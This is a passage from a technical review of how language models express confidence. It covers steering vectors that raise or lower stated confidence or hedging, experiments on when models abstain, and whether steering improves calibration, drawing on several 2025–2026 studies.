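The strongest evidence against a complete separation comes from Gemma 3 27B. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 in the main experiments on cached retrieval, and 0.68 when Kumaran and colleagues used a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit.

Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 is less at odds with perpendicular directions than it seems. Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly, and at that accuracy an AUROC of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3 between stated confidence and correctness, if ratings are roughly normally distributed. Miao and Ungar found correlations of similar size, 0.23 to 0.40, between accuracy and confidence readings in Qwen2.5-7B. Their correlations are between two readings from hidden states, while Gemma's involves actual outcomes, but both indicate a weak positive relationship.

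The tasks also differ. Miao and Ungar's models predict whether they can solve a problem, while Gemma rates an answer already in the prompt, so it can use that answer as evidence. Gemma is also instruction-tuned and about four times as large.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, decoded models' hidden states just before they answered multiple-choice questions. They concluded that stated confidence and token probability each capture only part of a richer internal state. Stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers less well than token probability did, but it helped predict when models would decline to answer, even after accounting for token probability. On this view, stated confidence omits part of the internal signal and includes something else that matters to the model's behaviour.

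Larger models don't necessarily give informative ratings. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so a rating was better evidence of which model had produced it than of whether the judgment was right. This is a single unusual task, and a model may have much less information to use when it judges an author's age than when it recalls a fact.

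## Steering a model to sound more or less confident

Adding a steering vector to a model's hidden states can raise or lower the confidence it states, without retraining. Kumaran and colleagues used such vectors to locate the confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B, but most researchers who build them want to control what a model writes. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) traces the method to 2019 work on LSTMs, an older type of neural network. In 2022, Subramani and two co-authors extended it to GPT-2 and introduced the term "steering vector", which at first meant a vector that makes a model write one exact sentence. They averaged these vectors separately for positive and negative reviews, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty". Confidence steering applies the same subtraction to ordinary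 hidden states.

### Building and adding the vector

As in the experiments on Gemma, researchers save hidden states from confident and unconfident cases and subtract the averages, $v = \mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}}$. The length of $v$ varies between models and layers, so they usually rescale it. Miao and Ungar divide it by its own length and multiply by $\bar{n}$, the average length of a hidden state at that layer. They then add a multiple of the result while the model writes:

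$$\hat{v} = \bar{n}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha \hat{v}$$

With this scaling, a strength of $\alpha = 0.5$ adds a vector half as long as a typical hidden state. Miao and Ungar chose the layer and strength using separate validation questions. They tried steering the last token of the prompt, every token of the answer, and both. Steering the answer tokens gave the most stable results.

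Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates and averaged (5, 6) for confident cases and (2, 2) for unconfident ones. The difference, (3, 4), has length 5. If a typical hidden state has length 10, the rescaled vector is (6, 8). A hidden state of (8, −6) then becomes (11, −2) at $\alpha = 0.5$ and (5, −10) at $\alpha = -0.5$.

At $\alpha = 0.75$, the largest strength in Miao and Ungar's main steering experiments, the same hidden state turns by 37° and becomes (12.5, 0).

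### Different questions or different prompts

The vector contains every average difference between the two groups, including differences unrelated to confidence, so how researchers form the groups matters a lot.

Ji and colleagues ask the model different questions, telling it to hedge if it is uncertain, and rank the questions by how much doubt another language model finds in the answers. They take the average hidden state at the last token of the question for the most hedged cases, subtract the average for the least hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. They call this direction the verbal uncertainty feature. Adding it makes the model hedge more.

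Questions that lead a model to hedge also tend to be harder or about more obscure subjects. In the example above, if the first coordinate tracked how famous the subject is and the second tracked how confident the answer will sound, the vector (3, 4) would change both. Ji and colleagues checked for a different problem, that the language model scoring the answers might respond to something other than doubt. When they instead selected questions by how closely the answers resembled stock phrases such as "I simply don't know", the resulting vector still controlled hedging in Llama 3.1 8B. That check doesn't address the differences in difficulty and obscurity between the questions.

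Miao and Ungar avoid this difference by comparing the same question under 11 versions of a prompt that asks how confident the model is that it can solve a problem. Ten versions add a note. One note tells the model to assume it is probably wrong and to rate most problems below 20, while another warns it against giving a right answer with low confidence. Let $h_{q,k}$ be the hidden state for question $q$ under version $k$, and $c_{q,k}$ the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1. The contrast for one question is

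$$\delta_q = \underset{k:\; c_{q,k} > 0.75}{\text{mean}} h_{q,k} \;-\; \underset{k:\; c_{q,k} < 0.25}{\text{mean}} h_{q,k}$$

and $v$ is the average of $\delta_q$ over all questions with at least one rating in each group. (For the strength experiments below, they describe the groups as the top and bottom quarters of ratings instead.) The fame of the subject is the same on both sides, so in the example it would cancel and leave (0, 4).

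The framing of the prompt differs within a question, although they write that this design also controls for it. They expected the highest ratings, 95 to 100, from the plain prompt with no note, while every version meant to produce low ratings urges caution. The vector may therefore partly represent the absence of a warning, or obedience to an instruction to write a low number. Steering the model while it rates something else, such as how interesting a problem is, could test this. A vector specific to confidence should not change that rating.

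### How far stated confidence moves

Miao and Ungar measured average stated confidence at seven steering strengths in three base models. The table gives the percentages at $\alpha$ = −0.75, 0 and 0.75, in that order.

| Model | MATH (competition problems) | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2, 45.3, 85.8 | 17.8, 48.1, 87.7 | 38.7, 51.8, 85.9 | 18.9, 48.5, 88.3 |
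| Mistral-7B | 23.1, 64.7, 99.0 | 34.5, 56.2, 94.5 | 24.0, 54.2, 92.6 | 25.8, 60.0, 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3, 66.0, 92.5 | 45.5, 60.6, 67.8 | 52.6, 60.2, 64.1 | 62.2, 66.6, 77.0 |

The vector clearly changes stated confidence. In Llama on MATH, stated confidence rises fairly steadily over the seven steering strengths: 18, 29, 37, 45, 55, 71 and 86. In Qwen2.5-7B, it changes almost as much on MATH but much less on the other datasets.

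Qwen's higher starting confidence can't be the main reason its confidence rose less than Mistral's on TriviaQA, although Miao and Ungar suggest that it left Qwen less room to rise. On TriviaQA, Qwen started at 60.6 and rose by 7 points, while Mistral started at 56.2 and rose by 38. On MATH, Qwen started higher, at 66.0, and still rose by more than 26 points. Qwen's vector may be partly specific to mathematics, since several of the notes in the prompts mention mathematical ability.

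Ji and colleagues found the same overall pattern for hedging in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In one example, a model had correctly answered that the third river around Manhattan, after the Hudson and the East, is the Harlem River. At a steering strength of 0.14, it wrote that it was uncertain about the third river, then named the Harlem River and added that some consider it a strait. At 0.70, it again expressed uncertainty and gave the right name. At 1.4, it wrote only that it could not verify the name.

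### Transfer to other questions and to instruction-tuned models

Miao and Ungar also built vectors from MATH alone and tested them on the other three datasets. As steering strength increased from −0.75 to 0.75, average confidence on TriviaQA rose from 6.0% to 76.5% in Llama, from 10.8% to 85.0% in Mistral, and from 52.7% to 64.3% in Qwen. They conclude that the confidence direction generalizes across subjects, which fits the results for Llama and Mistral better than those for Qwen.

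The unsteered values in this experiment don't match the earlier ones. Llama's average on MMLU is 18.7% here and 48.5% in the table above. The two experiments must differ in some way other than steering, so only changes within each experiment are comparable.

The verbal uncertainty feature also transfers between datasets. Ji and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on search queries from NQ-Open whenever a detector flagged a likely hallucination. The average doubt score of wrong answers rose from 0.37 to 0.54, whether the vector came from TriviaQA or from NQ-Open.

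Steering transfers more easily between subjects than between ways of expressing confidence. Miao and Ungar always ask for a number, and Ji and colleagues always score hedging. When Mazzaccara and colleagues amplified certain features in Qwen3-4B, the model changed "is" to "might" but its numerical ratings barely moved, so a vector for one format may not work for another.

Vectors from base models also work in their instruction-tuned versions, though the response is far from linear. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stated an average confidence of 87.8% without steering, 85.8% at a strength of −0.25, 39.2% at −0.5 and 11.4% at −0.75. The softmax function can produce such a drop when a model strongly prefers one rating, because the average changes little until the logits of other ratings get close. For example, if a model chooses between ratings of 90 and 10, and the logit for 90 is 4 higher, the average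 rating is 89. If each steering step lowers this difference by 2, the average falls to 80, then 50, then 20.

This transfer shows that the direction survives later training. Miao and Ungar also take it as support for their view that overconfidence is a readout failure. But a vector that simply made low numbers more likely would transfer too, so the results don't show that the direction carries an accurate estimate.

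### Directions for different kinds of uncertainty

A model may have reason to doubt its answer because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks a fact, but a single confidence direction does not distinguish between the two. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) builds vectors for ambiguity alone by comparing ambiguous sentences with minimal rewrites that remove the ambiguity. This method does not rely on the model's own ratings or on instructions about confidence.

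To check the vectors, they asked models whether a sentence $s$ is ambiguous and measured the preference for "yes", $\psi(s) = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$. The effect of steering is the difference between this preference when they add the vector and when they subtract it:

$$\Delta(s) = \psi_{+}(s) - \psi_{-}(s)$$

A vector is selective if the average $\Delta$ is larger for ambiguous sentences than for their clear rewrites. If the averages were 1.2 and 0.9, selectivity would be 0.3, and most of the effect would be a general push towards "yes". Nikas and colleagues found that steering was selective, mainly in the lower-middle layers, but that the effect was weak.

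The researchers also asked a model when the current Dalai Lama was born. When they added the ambiguity vector, the model wrote that the phrase could be slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title. The word "current" specifies which person is meant, so steering made the model express a doubt that the question doesn't justify.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, distinguish four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness (missing information), conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They build the directions from words instead of example questions. For a word $a$, they compute

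$$g_a = \bar{J}^{\top}(\gamma \odot u_a)$$

where $u_a$ is the word's row in the unembedding matrix, $\gamma$ is the fixed scaling in the final normalisation, and $\bar{J}$ is a matrix that describes how, on average, small changes to a hidden state at one layer affect the final layer. Moving a hidden state along $g_a$ should make the model more disposed to produce that word. For each category they average these directions over words of doubt, such as "contradictory" or "inconclusive", and subtract the average for words of certainty. They then adjust the four results to be perpendicular to one another.

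To follow uncertainty through a text, they project each token's hidden state onto the four directions, which gives four readings $x_c$. They convert these into positive scores and combine them:

$$s_c = \log\left(1 + e^{\,2x_c / \lVert x \rVert}\right), \qquad A = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_c s_c^2}$$

The combined score $A$ is about 2.63 when a hidden state points equally towards all four kinds of uncertainty and 0.63 when it points equally away from them. The relative sizes of the $s_c$ give the mix of categories at that token.

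In one example, Qwen3.5-27B answered a question about whether Hamlet was left-handed and loved Ophelia. The main category was incompleteness while the model wrote that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness, then conflicting evidence as the answer contrasted Hamlet's love with his cruelty, and finally general uncertainty at the last word, "her". The first two readings make sense, but the last is hard to interpret. The method makes such readings likely because dividing by $\lVert x \rVert$ discards how strongly the hidden state aligns with any of the directions, so even a token about which the model is certain receives a mix of categories.

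The categories may also overlap in the model, even though the method treats them as separate. Braun and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a problem is present, such as a kitten that weighs 9 kilograms instead of 4. They subtracted Qwen3.5's average hidden state for one set of prompts from its average for the other, and found that the resulting directions corresponded to fitting words, including "ambiguous", "controversial" and "dubious". But the directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65 with one another, which means that much of what they represent is common to all three.

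Together, the four directions help predict errors. Braun and colleagues multiplied $A$, measured at the marker that ends the model's reasoning, by the average token entropy of the reasoning. Among responses of similar length, this score had an AUROC of 0.68 for Gemma 4 31B (compared with 0.66 for entropy alone), 0.71 for Qwen3.5-27B (0.69) and 0.68 for Magistral Small (0.63). Controlling for length matters because length alone had an average AUROC of 0.69 without the control and 0.52 with it.

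They steered only Qwen3.5, along one direction at a time, either while it processed the prompt or during 50 tokens of its reasoning. Steering made its output more hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions, and the ambiguity direction made it express doubt about the steered part of its reasoning. The evidence is a set of examples at increasing steering strengths, without counts over many questions. The examples support the claim that the directions affect behaviour, but they don't establish whether each direction reliably produces its own kind of doubt.

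### Side effects

Steering can make a model worse at its task. Miao and Ungar found this when they steered a model while it was solving problems, so they steer only in a separate run in which the model rates the problem without solving it. This keeps steering from affecting the answer but requires running the model twice.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) says a major drawback of these methods is that the result depends heavily on the chosen strength and the length of the vector. Ji and colleagues added vectors of length 1 and had to set the maximum strength separately for each model: 0.4 for Mistral 7B, 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3 for Qwen2.5 7B and 4 for Llama 3.1 70B. They attribute Qwen's weak response to its longer hidden states, in which a vector of fixed length makes less difference. That is probably only part of the reason, since Miao and Ungar scaled their vectors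 to the hidden states and a Qwen model still responded least on all four datasets.

Nikas and colleagues express steering strength as a percentage of the hidden state's length, which makes models easier to compare. But this percentage is an incomplete measure when researchers steer several layers. Braun and colleagues use strengths of only 0.03 to 0.17, but they add a vector at each of 23 layers, and the residual stream carries each one forward. At a strength of 0.09, the additions could total about twice the length of the original hidden state if they all pointed the same way.

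Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. In Subramani's account, steering GPT-2 away from "the taste is excellent!" had no effect at low strengths, then gave "the taste is bitter and bitter", and finally "taste is bitter taste is bitter". Newer models have the same problem. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that uniformly steering Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty and compassion made its text less coherent at higher strengths. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covers traits such as personality, coherence scores averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. None of these experiments involved confidence. The risk is greater for vectors that change hedging throughout an answer than for those that change a one-number rating, which leaves little text in which incoherence could show.

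A vector can also change behaviour unintentionally. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric, so steering one behaviour could strengthen a second even though steering the second weakened the first. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects. So although the directions for accuracy and stated confidence in Qwen2.5-7B are nearly perpendicular, steering one may still affect the other.

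Steering a model towards doubt on every input makes it express doubt even when it shouldn't. *AmbiSteer* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, warns that this can lead to needless requests for clarification or references to things that aren't in the picture. It proposes steering only when a probe classifies the input as ambiguous.

### Whether the vector changes belief or only tone

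A model that states 20% instead of 80% may have lowered its estimate of its chances, or it may only have become more likely to write a low number. The results fit the second explanation well. Miao and Ungar steer late layers (24 in Llama and 27 in Mistral) at the tokens where the model writes its rating, and a vector that raised the logits of low numbers would produce the same results.

Miao and Ungar's measurements suggest, however, that steering may affect more than the model's output. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the layer they steer, the confidence and accuracy directions had a cosine similarity of 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating. At a strength of 0.75, a vector with that similarity would also move the hidden state along the accuracy direction by about a fifth of its typical length. Because this shift would be the same for every question, it could make the model less confident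 overall without helping it identify which answers are wrong. Miao and Ungar therefore set the strength separately for each question.

Kumaran and colleagues have better evidence that steering can change more than wording. They used GPT-4o-mini to confirm that none of the answers in their data contained hedging words, so their vector doesn't simply represent a hesitant style. Steering at the newline after the answer also changed information that the model later used to produce the rating. That information may be an estimate of correctness or only an input to one.

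When steering makes a model hedge, the change often looks like one of tone. The answer that expressed uncertainty about Manhattan's third river named the river correctly in the same sentence. In another example from Ji and colleagues, a model's four answers about the 2013 Grand National all named the right horse, Auroras Encore, but differed on details such as the jockey. Those differences raised the answers' semantic entropy, which triggered steering. The steered model declined to name the winner because it lacked "real-time data access", which isn't needed for the result of an old race. The response seems to be a stock refusal, with no sign of new doubt about the horse.

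If steering a model towards doubt really changes its beliefs, the model should give lower confidence ratings in every format, its sampled answers should vary more, and it should withhold answers more often when mistakes have serious consequences.

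## Whether steering confidence changes what a model does

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether steering a model's confidence changes how often it withholds answers. In the first phase, Kumaran and colleagues measured each model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. In the second, they asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. In the third, they steered one model while it chose whether to answer or abstain, and in the fourth, they told the models how confident they needed to be to answer.

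### Implied and instructed thresholds

The questions came from a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Each had one right answer and three wrong ones, and in the first phase the models had to pick one of the four. In most of this study, "confidence" means the probability of the chosen option's token after temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant. The researchers chose the constant that minimised ECE on 1,000 other questions.

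In the second phase, the models could abstain on the same questions by choosing a fifth option. The prompt urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right.

To relate abstention to confidence, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model,

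$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)}}$$

where $C$ is the confidence from the first phase and $D$ is how easy the question is, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 runs. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the exponent is zero, which gives an implied threshold of

$$C_{50} = -\frac{\beta_0 + \beta_D D}{\beta_C}$$

For GPT-4o this threshold was about 77%. The threshold is soft, so with the reported slope, $\beta_C = -4.87$, GPT-4o would still abstain on about 35% of questions at 90% confidence and answer about 21% at 50% confidence. Its value is uncertain, because the published coefficients for a model with confidence as the only predictor ($\beta_0 = 2.746$, $\beta_C = -4.871$) give a threshold of 56%.

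Confidence predicted abstention much more accurately than the difficulty or content of the question did. Its pseudo-$R^2$, which measures how much better a statistical model fits than one that always predicts the average rate, was 0.106, compared with 0.019 for difficulty and 0.017 for content. Most of the variation in abstention remained unexplained, but this is better evidence that the network compares its confidence with a cutoff than the implied threshold is. Any curve that falls from mostly abstaining to mostly answering crosses 50% somewhere, so a threshold can be calculated even if the network doesn't use one.

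In the fourth phase, the models were instructed to rate their confidence silently and answer only if it exceeded a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The last column of the table gives the threshold at which a model with 80% confidence was equally likely to answer or abstain. For a calibrated model that followed the instruction exactly, this threshold would be 80%.

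| Model | Abstained in second phase | Implied threshold | Switching point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |

GPT-4o declined to answer far more often than its instructions required. Each ten-point rise in the threshold raised its accuracy on answered questions by only about 1.1 percentage points.

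Gemma's behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. With that prompt, the instructed threshold alone gave a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.342, and adding Gemma's confidence raised it only to 0.368. For GPT-4o, adding confidence raised it from 0.105 to 0.241. Gemma seems to have responded mainly to the threshold stated in the prompt, which matters because Kumaran and colleagues steered this model.

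### Steering Gemma towards answering or abstaining

For the steering phase, the researchers returned to the cautious prompt of the second phase. They built a vector by subtracting average hidden states at the last token of the prompt, just before Gemma chose an option. To sort the cases, they used the margin between the most probable answer and the option to abstain:

$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,2,3,4\}} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

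They contrasted 25 large-margin cases with 25 small-margin ones, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. They added the vector to one layer at a time, scaled to at most 6% of the typical length of a hidden state, while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Without steering, it abstained on about 28%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence setting to 53.7% at the high-confidence setting.

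At the low-confidence extreme, Gemma answered 33.5% of all questions, getting about 20% of the total right and 14% wrong. At the high-confidence extreme, it answered 93%, getting about 50% of the total right and 43% wrong. The additional answers were therefore right about half the time. Steering greatly changed how many questions Gemma answered, but the ones it left unanswered at low confidence were only slightly harder for it than the ones it answered.

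### What the mediation analysis can separate

Steering could reduce abstention by making Gemma more confident in its answers, or by making it more willing to answer at a given level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through variables measured along the way. Their first mediator is the change in the margin between answering and abstaining:

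$$M_1 = \Delta \max_i C_i - \Delta C_{\text{abstain}}$$

The second represents a change in the decision rule. They fitted one curve relating abstention to the highest answer confidence $C_m$ without steering, and another with steering, then took the difference between them at the same confidence:

$$M_2 = \sigma(\alpha_s + \beta_s C_m) - \sigma(\alpha_b + \beta_b C_m)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the subscripts $s$ and $b$ stand for steered and baseline.

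Each unit of steering strength raised $M_1$ by 0.107, and each unit of $M_1$ lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −0.55, or 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. The changed decision rule accounted for 26.2% of the total, and the remaining direct effect of −0.32 was 39%. These percentages sum to more than 100% because effects on log-odds don't add up exactly in this kind of analysis.

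Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence. But their first mediator, the margin, includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative. A change in the margin therefore almost has to explain any change in abstention, whatever caused the abstention to change.

Suppose Gemma gives the four answers probabilities of 0.37, 0.15, 0.13 and 0.10, and abstaining 0.25. (The 0.37 and 0.25 are its actual averages without steering.) Now suppose a vector only raises the logit for abstaining by 0.69, which doubles its weight. The probabilities become 0.30, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.40, and Gemma abstains. The mediator shows a shift of −0.22 in "confidence", although the leading answer still has 49% of the probability that goes to real answers, as before.

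The steering vector has the same weakness. The average probability of abstaining was 0.12 in the large-margin cases and 0.27 in the small-margin cases, so the difference between their hidden states may partly encode a tendency to abstain. The researchers built the vector this way so that it would come from the setting in which Gemma makes the decision.

The paper's controls don't separate confidence from a preference for the abstain option. Repeating the mediation analysis with two measures of question difficulty attributed 71.0% and 70.5% of the effect to confidence, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the result. The paper reports no steering with random vectors, a vector from the first phase, or a vector with the direction for abstaining removed. A simple check would be to rescale the four answer probabilities to sum to one and see whether steering still changes the highest of them.

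*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides part of the missing evidence. Gemma 4 31B first answered a question and rated its confidence, under a prompt that didn't mention abstaining. A separate prompt then asked it to choose between showing that answer to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know". Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence, taken from the first stage, changed how often the model abstained in the second. Because the model hadn't yet seen the option to abstain in the first stage, the direction can't encode a preference for that option. It could still encode a general readiness to stand by an answer, which is how Kumaran interprets stated confidence.

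### Stated confidence as readiness to commit

In the four-phase study, Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence in their first-phase answers in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The table compares these ratings with scaled token probability. The abstention columns give the pseudo-$R^2$ in the second phase. Each of these fits includes difficulty, question content and the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia.

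| Model | Correctness: token probability (AUROC) | Correctness: stated confidence (AUROC) | Abstention: token probability | Abstention: stated confidence | Abstention: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

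The contrast is sharpest in Gemma. Its stated confidence was barely better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it predicted abstention better than token probability did.

Kumaran measured this difference directly, by subtracting one AUROC from another:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

He tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. For confidence stated in words, the gap was between 0.05 and 0.26 in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.13. For scaled token probability, the median was 0.02.

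A positive gap could appear even if stated confidence measured only correctness. If a model withheld every answer it had rated below 60%, its ratings would predict abstention perfectly, even if they were very noisy estimates of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but barely predicted correctness. It could be a separate readiness to commit, or an error that affects both the rating and the later decision. Either way, steering it would change the model's behaviour without improving its decisions about when to answer.

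However, every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points depending on the model and the questions.

Hidden states contain information about the decision to abstain that neither measure of confidence captures. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its first-phase answer, when it had no option to abstain. The probe predicted second-phase abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after they controlled for both token probability and stated confidence. Also controlling for difficulty and question content lowered this only to 0.75. They don't know what the additional signal represents. It might reflect that none of the four options looks familiar, which would be a good reason to abstain when the prompt warns of questions with no correct answer.

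### Detecting and correcting errors

Low confidence can also lead a model to revise an answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed the model each of its answers in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was correct. In a third prompt, they asked for a final answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always wrote its most probable tokens, so the improvement didn't come from random sampling.

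As described earlier, stated confidence predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject, while token probability did not. Gemma then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only 27% of those it had accepted. Part of that difference must come from the prompt, because the request for a final answer included Gemma's own verdict, and a rejection in the prompt would encourage a different answer.

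Detecting an error did not mean the model could fix it. Gemma changed 856 wrong answers, and only about a third of the new ones were right, whether or not it had rejected the original. Its stated confidence hardly predicted which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.52). A probe on the newline after the original answer reached 0.61. The corresponding probe in Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the best combination of the model's outputs.

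The probe scored much higher, 0.81 to 0.86, when the researchers replaced Gemma's answers with wrong ones written by GPT-4o. But Gemma had originally answered most of these questions correctly, and when it changed a planted answer, its new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time. Predicting success here therefore mostly means predicting whether Gemma knows the answer, which a probe might do from the question alone.

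The same experiment shows that Gemma's verdicts depend on how plausible an answer is. It accepted 31% of plausible wrong answers, 11% of clearly wrong answers on the right topic and 2% of unrelated ones. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions, even though the prompt attributed all of these answers to someone else. A model's own mistakes are presumably the wrong answers it rates most plausible, which limits how many of them it can catch by checking its answers.

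As described earlier, restoring the newline's hidden state can recover much of Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. That experiment measured only Gemma's verdict on its answers, so the evidence that the same signal helps Gemma correct them is still correlational.

### Steering before and after a model commits to an answer

When a model reasons in writing, the effect of steering may depend on how far the model is into its reasoning. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* with Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small model prompted to think step by step. They chose four questions on which the model was unsure, with its most common final answer appearing in only four to six of ten samples.

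To measure uncertainty at each token of a response, the researchers replaced that token with other likely tokens and let the model finish the text many times. The outcome distribution $o_t$ is the share of these continuations that end in each answer, weighted by the probability of the tokens. If half the continuations from token 50 end in answer B after weighting, then $o_{50}(B) = 0.5$.

They then built a steering vector for a particular answer $A$ by subtracting averages, using 500 responses that ended in $A$ and 500 that ended in something else. They added this vector at token $t$ and at every later token, sampled ten continuations, and compared the results with the unsteered distribution:

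$$\text{steering success}_t = \frac{\text{steered continuations that end in } A}{10} - o_t(A)$$

In one question, a shop makes a 10% profit by selling a book for 27.50, and the model has to find the percentage profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the right answer is a 3% profit. The model worked out the cost correctly, but then wrote that it would calculate the "loss" and answered with a 3% loss. Steering towards the right answer worked fairly well until the word "loss", when the right answer became much less likely and steering success fell almost to zero.

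Across the tokens of this response, steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the probability of the target answer without steering, both on logarithmic scales. The correlation averaged 0.64 over the four questions. Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer while it is still uncertain about its final answer.

Four questions and one small model are weak evidence, and part of the relationship comes from the measure itself. If 90% of continuations already end in the target answer, steering can add at most 10 percentage points. Steering's failure to raise a low probability is more informative, because there was plenty of room for an increase. It probably failed because the word "loss" was already in the text, where every later token could attend to it, so the vector had to counteract the effect of what the model had already written.

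The vectors in this study push the model towards a particular answer rather than towards confidence or doubt. If the same pattern holds for confidence, steering should change a model's decisions most when two options are close. The abstention experiment fits this prediction. Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma just before it chose, when its best answer and the option to abstain had average probabilities of 0.37 and 0.25, so a small shift could often reverse the choice. The same vector might do much less after a long chain of reasoning has made one answer much more likely than the others.

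Finding the tokens at which a model is still undecided takes a lot of compute, because the resampling can require millions of tokens for a single response. Zur and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the outcome distribution from one hidden state, using ten algebra questions. The average error (Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 0.11 with Llama's own hidden states and 0.19 with Gemma-2 2B's when it was given the same text, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Most of the information was therefore available from the text, and Llama's own states added a little more. Some of the difference could be because Gemma-2 2B is smaller.

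## Whether steering improves calibration

Steering can make a model sound less sure and decline more questions, but it improves calibration only if it brings the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. Even then, the model may not give lower confidence ratings to wrong answers than to right ones, and without that difference the ratings can't help a user decide which answers to trust.

### What a single shift can fix

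Let $c_q$ be the confidence a model states on question $q$, and $a_q$ its chance of answering that question correctly. The mean squared gap between them has two parts:

$$\text{mean}\,(c_q - a_q)^2 = (\bar{c} - \bar{a})^2 + \text{Var}(c_q - a_q)$$

The first part is the square of the average overconfidence. Subtracting the same number from every rating can reduce it to zero. The second part measures how much the gap varies from question to question, and a uniform shift leaves it unchanged. In the earlier example of ten answers, such a shift from 90% to 60% removed the calibration error but left AUROC at 0.5.

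Adding one vector to every hidden state can lower some confidence ratings and leave others unchanged, whereas subtracting one number from every rating lowers them all equally. Suppose a model chooses between "95" and "20" and always writes the likelier one. The logit for "95" is higher by 3 on one question and by 1 on another, so the model writes 95 both times. A vector that lowers both differences by 2 leaves them at 1 and −1, so the model now writes 95 for the first question and 20 for the second. If the first answer is right and the second is wrong, AUROC improves. The vector makes an existing difference in the logits show up in the ratings, which helps only if that difference is related to correctness.

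Steering each question by a different amount can add information if the amount comes from a better source than the model's own rating, such as a probe. But even if steering hit its target every time, the model would only be stating the probe's estimate, so its rating would have the same AUROC as the probe.

### Steering each question to a probe's estimate

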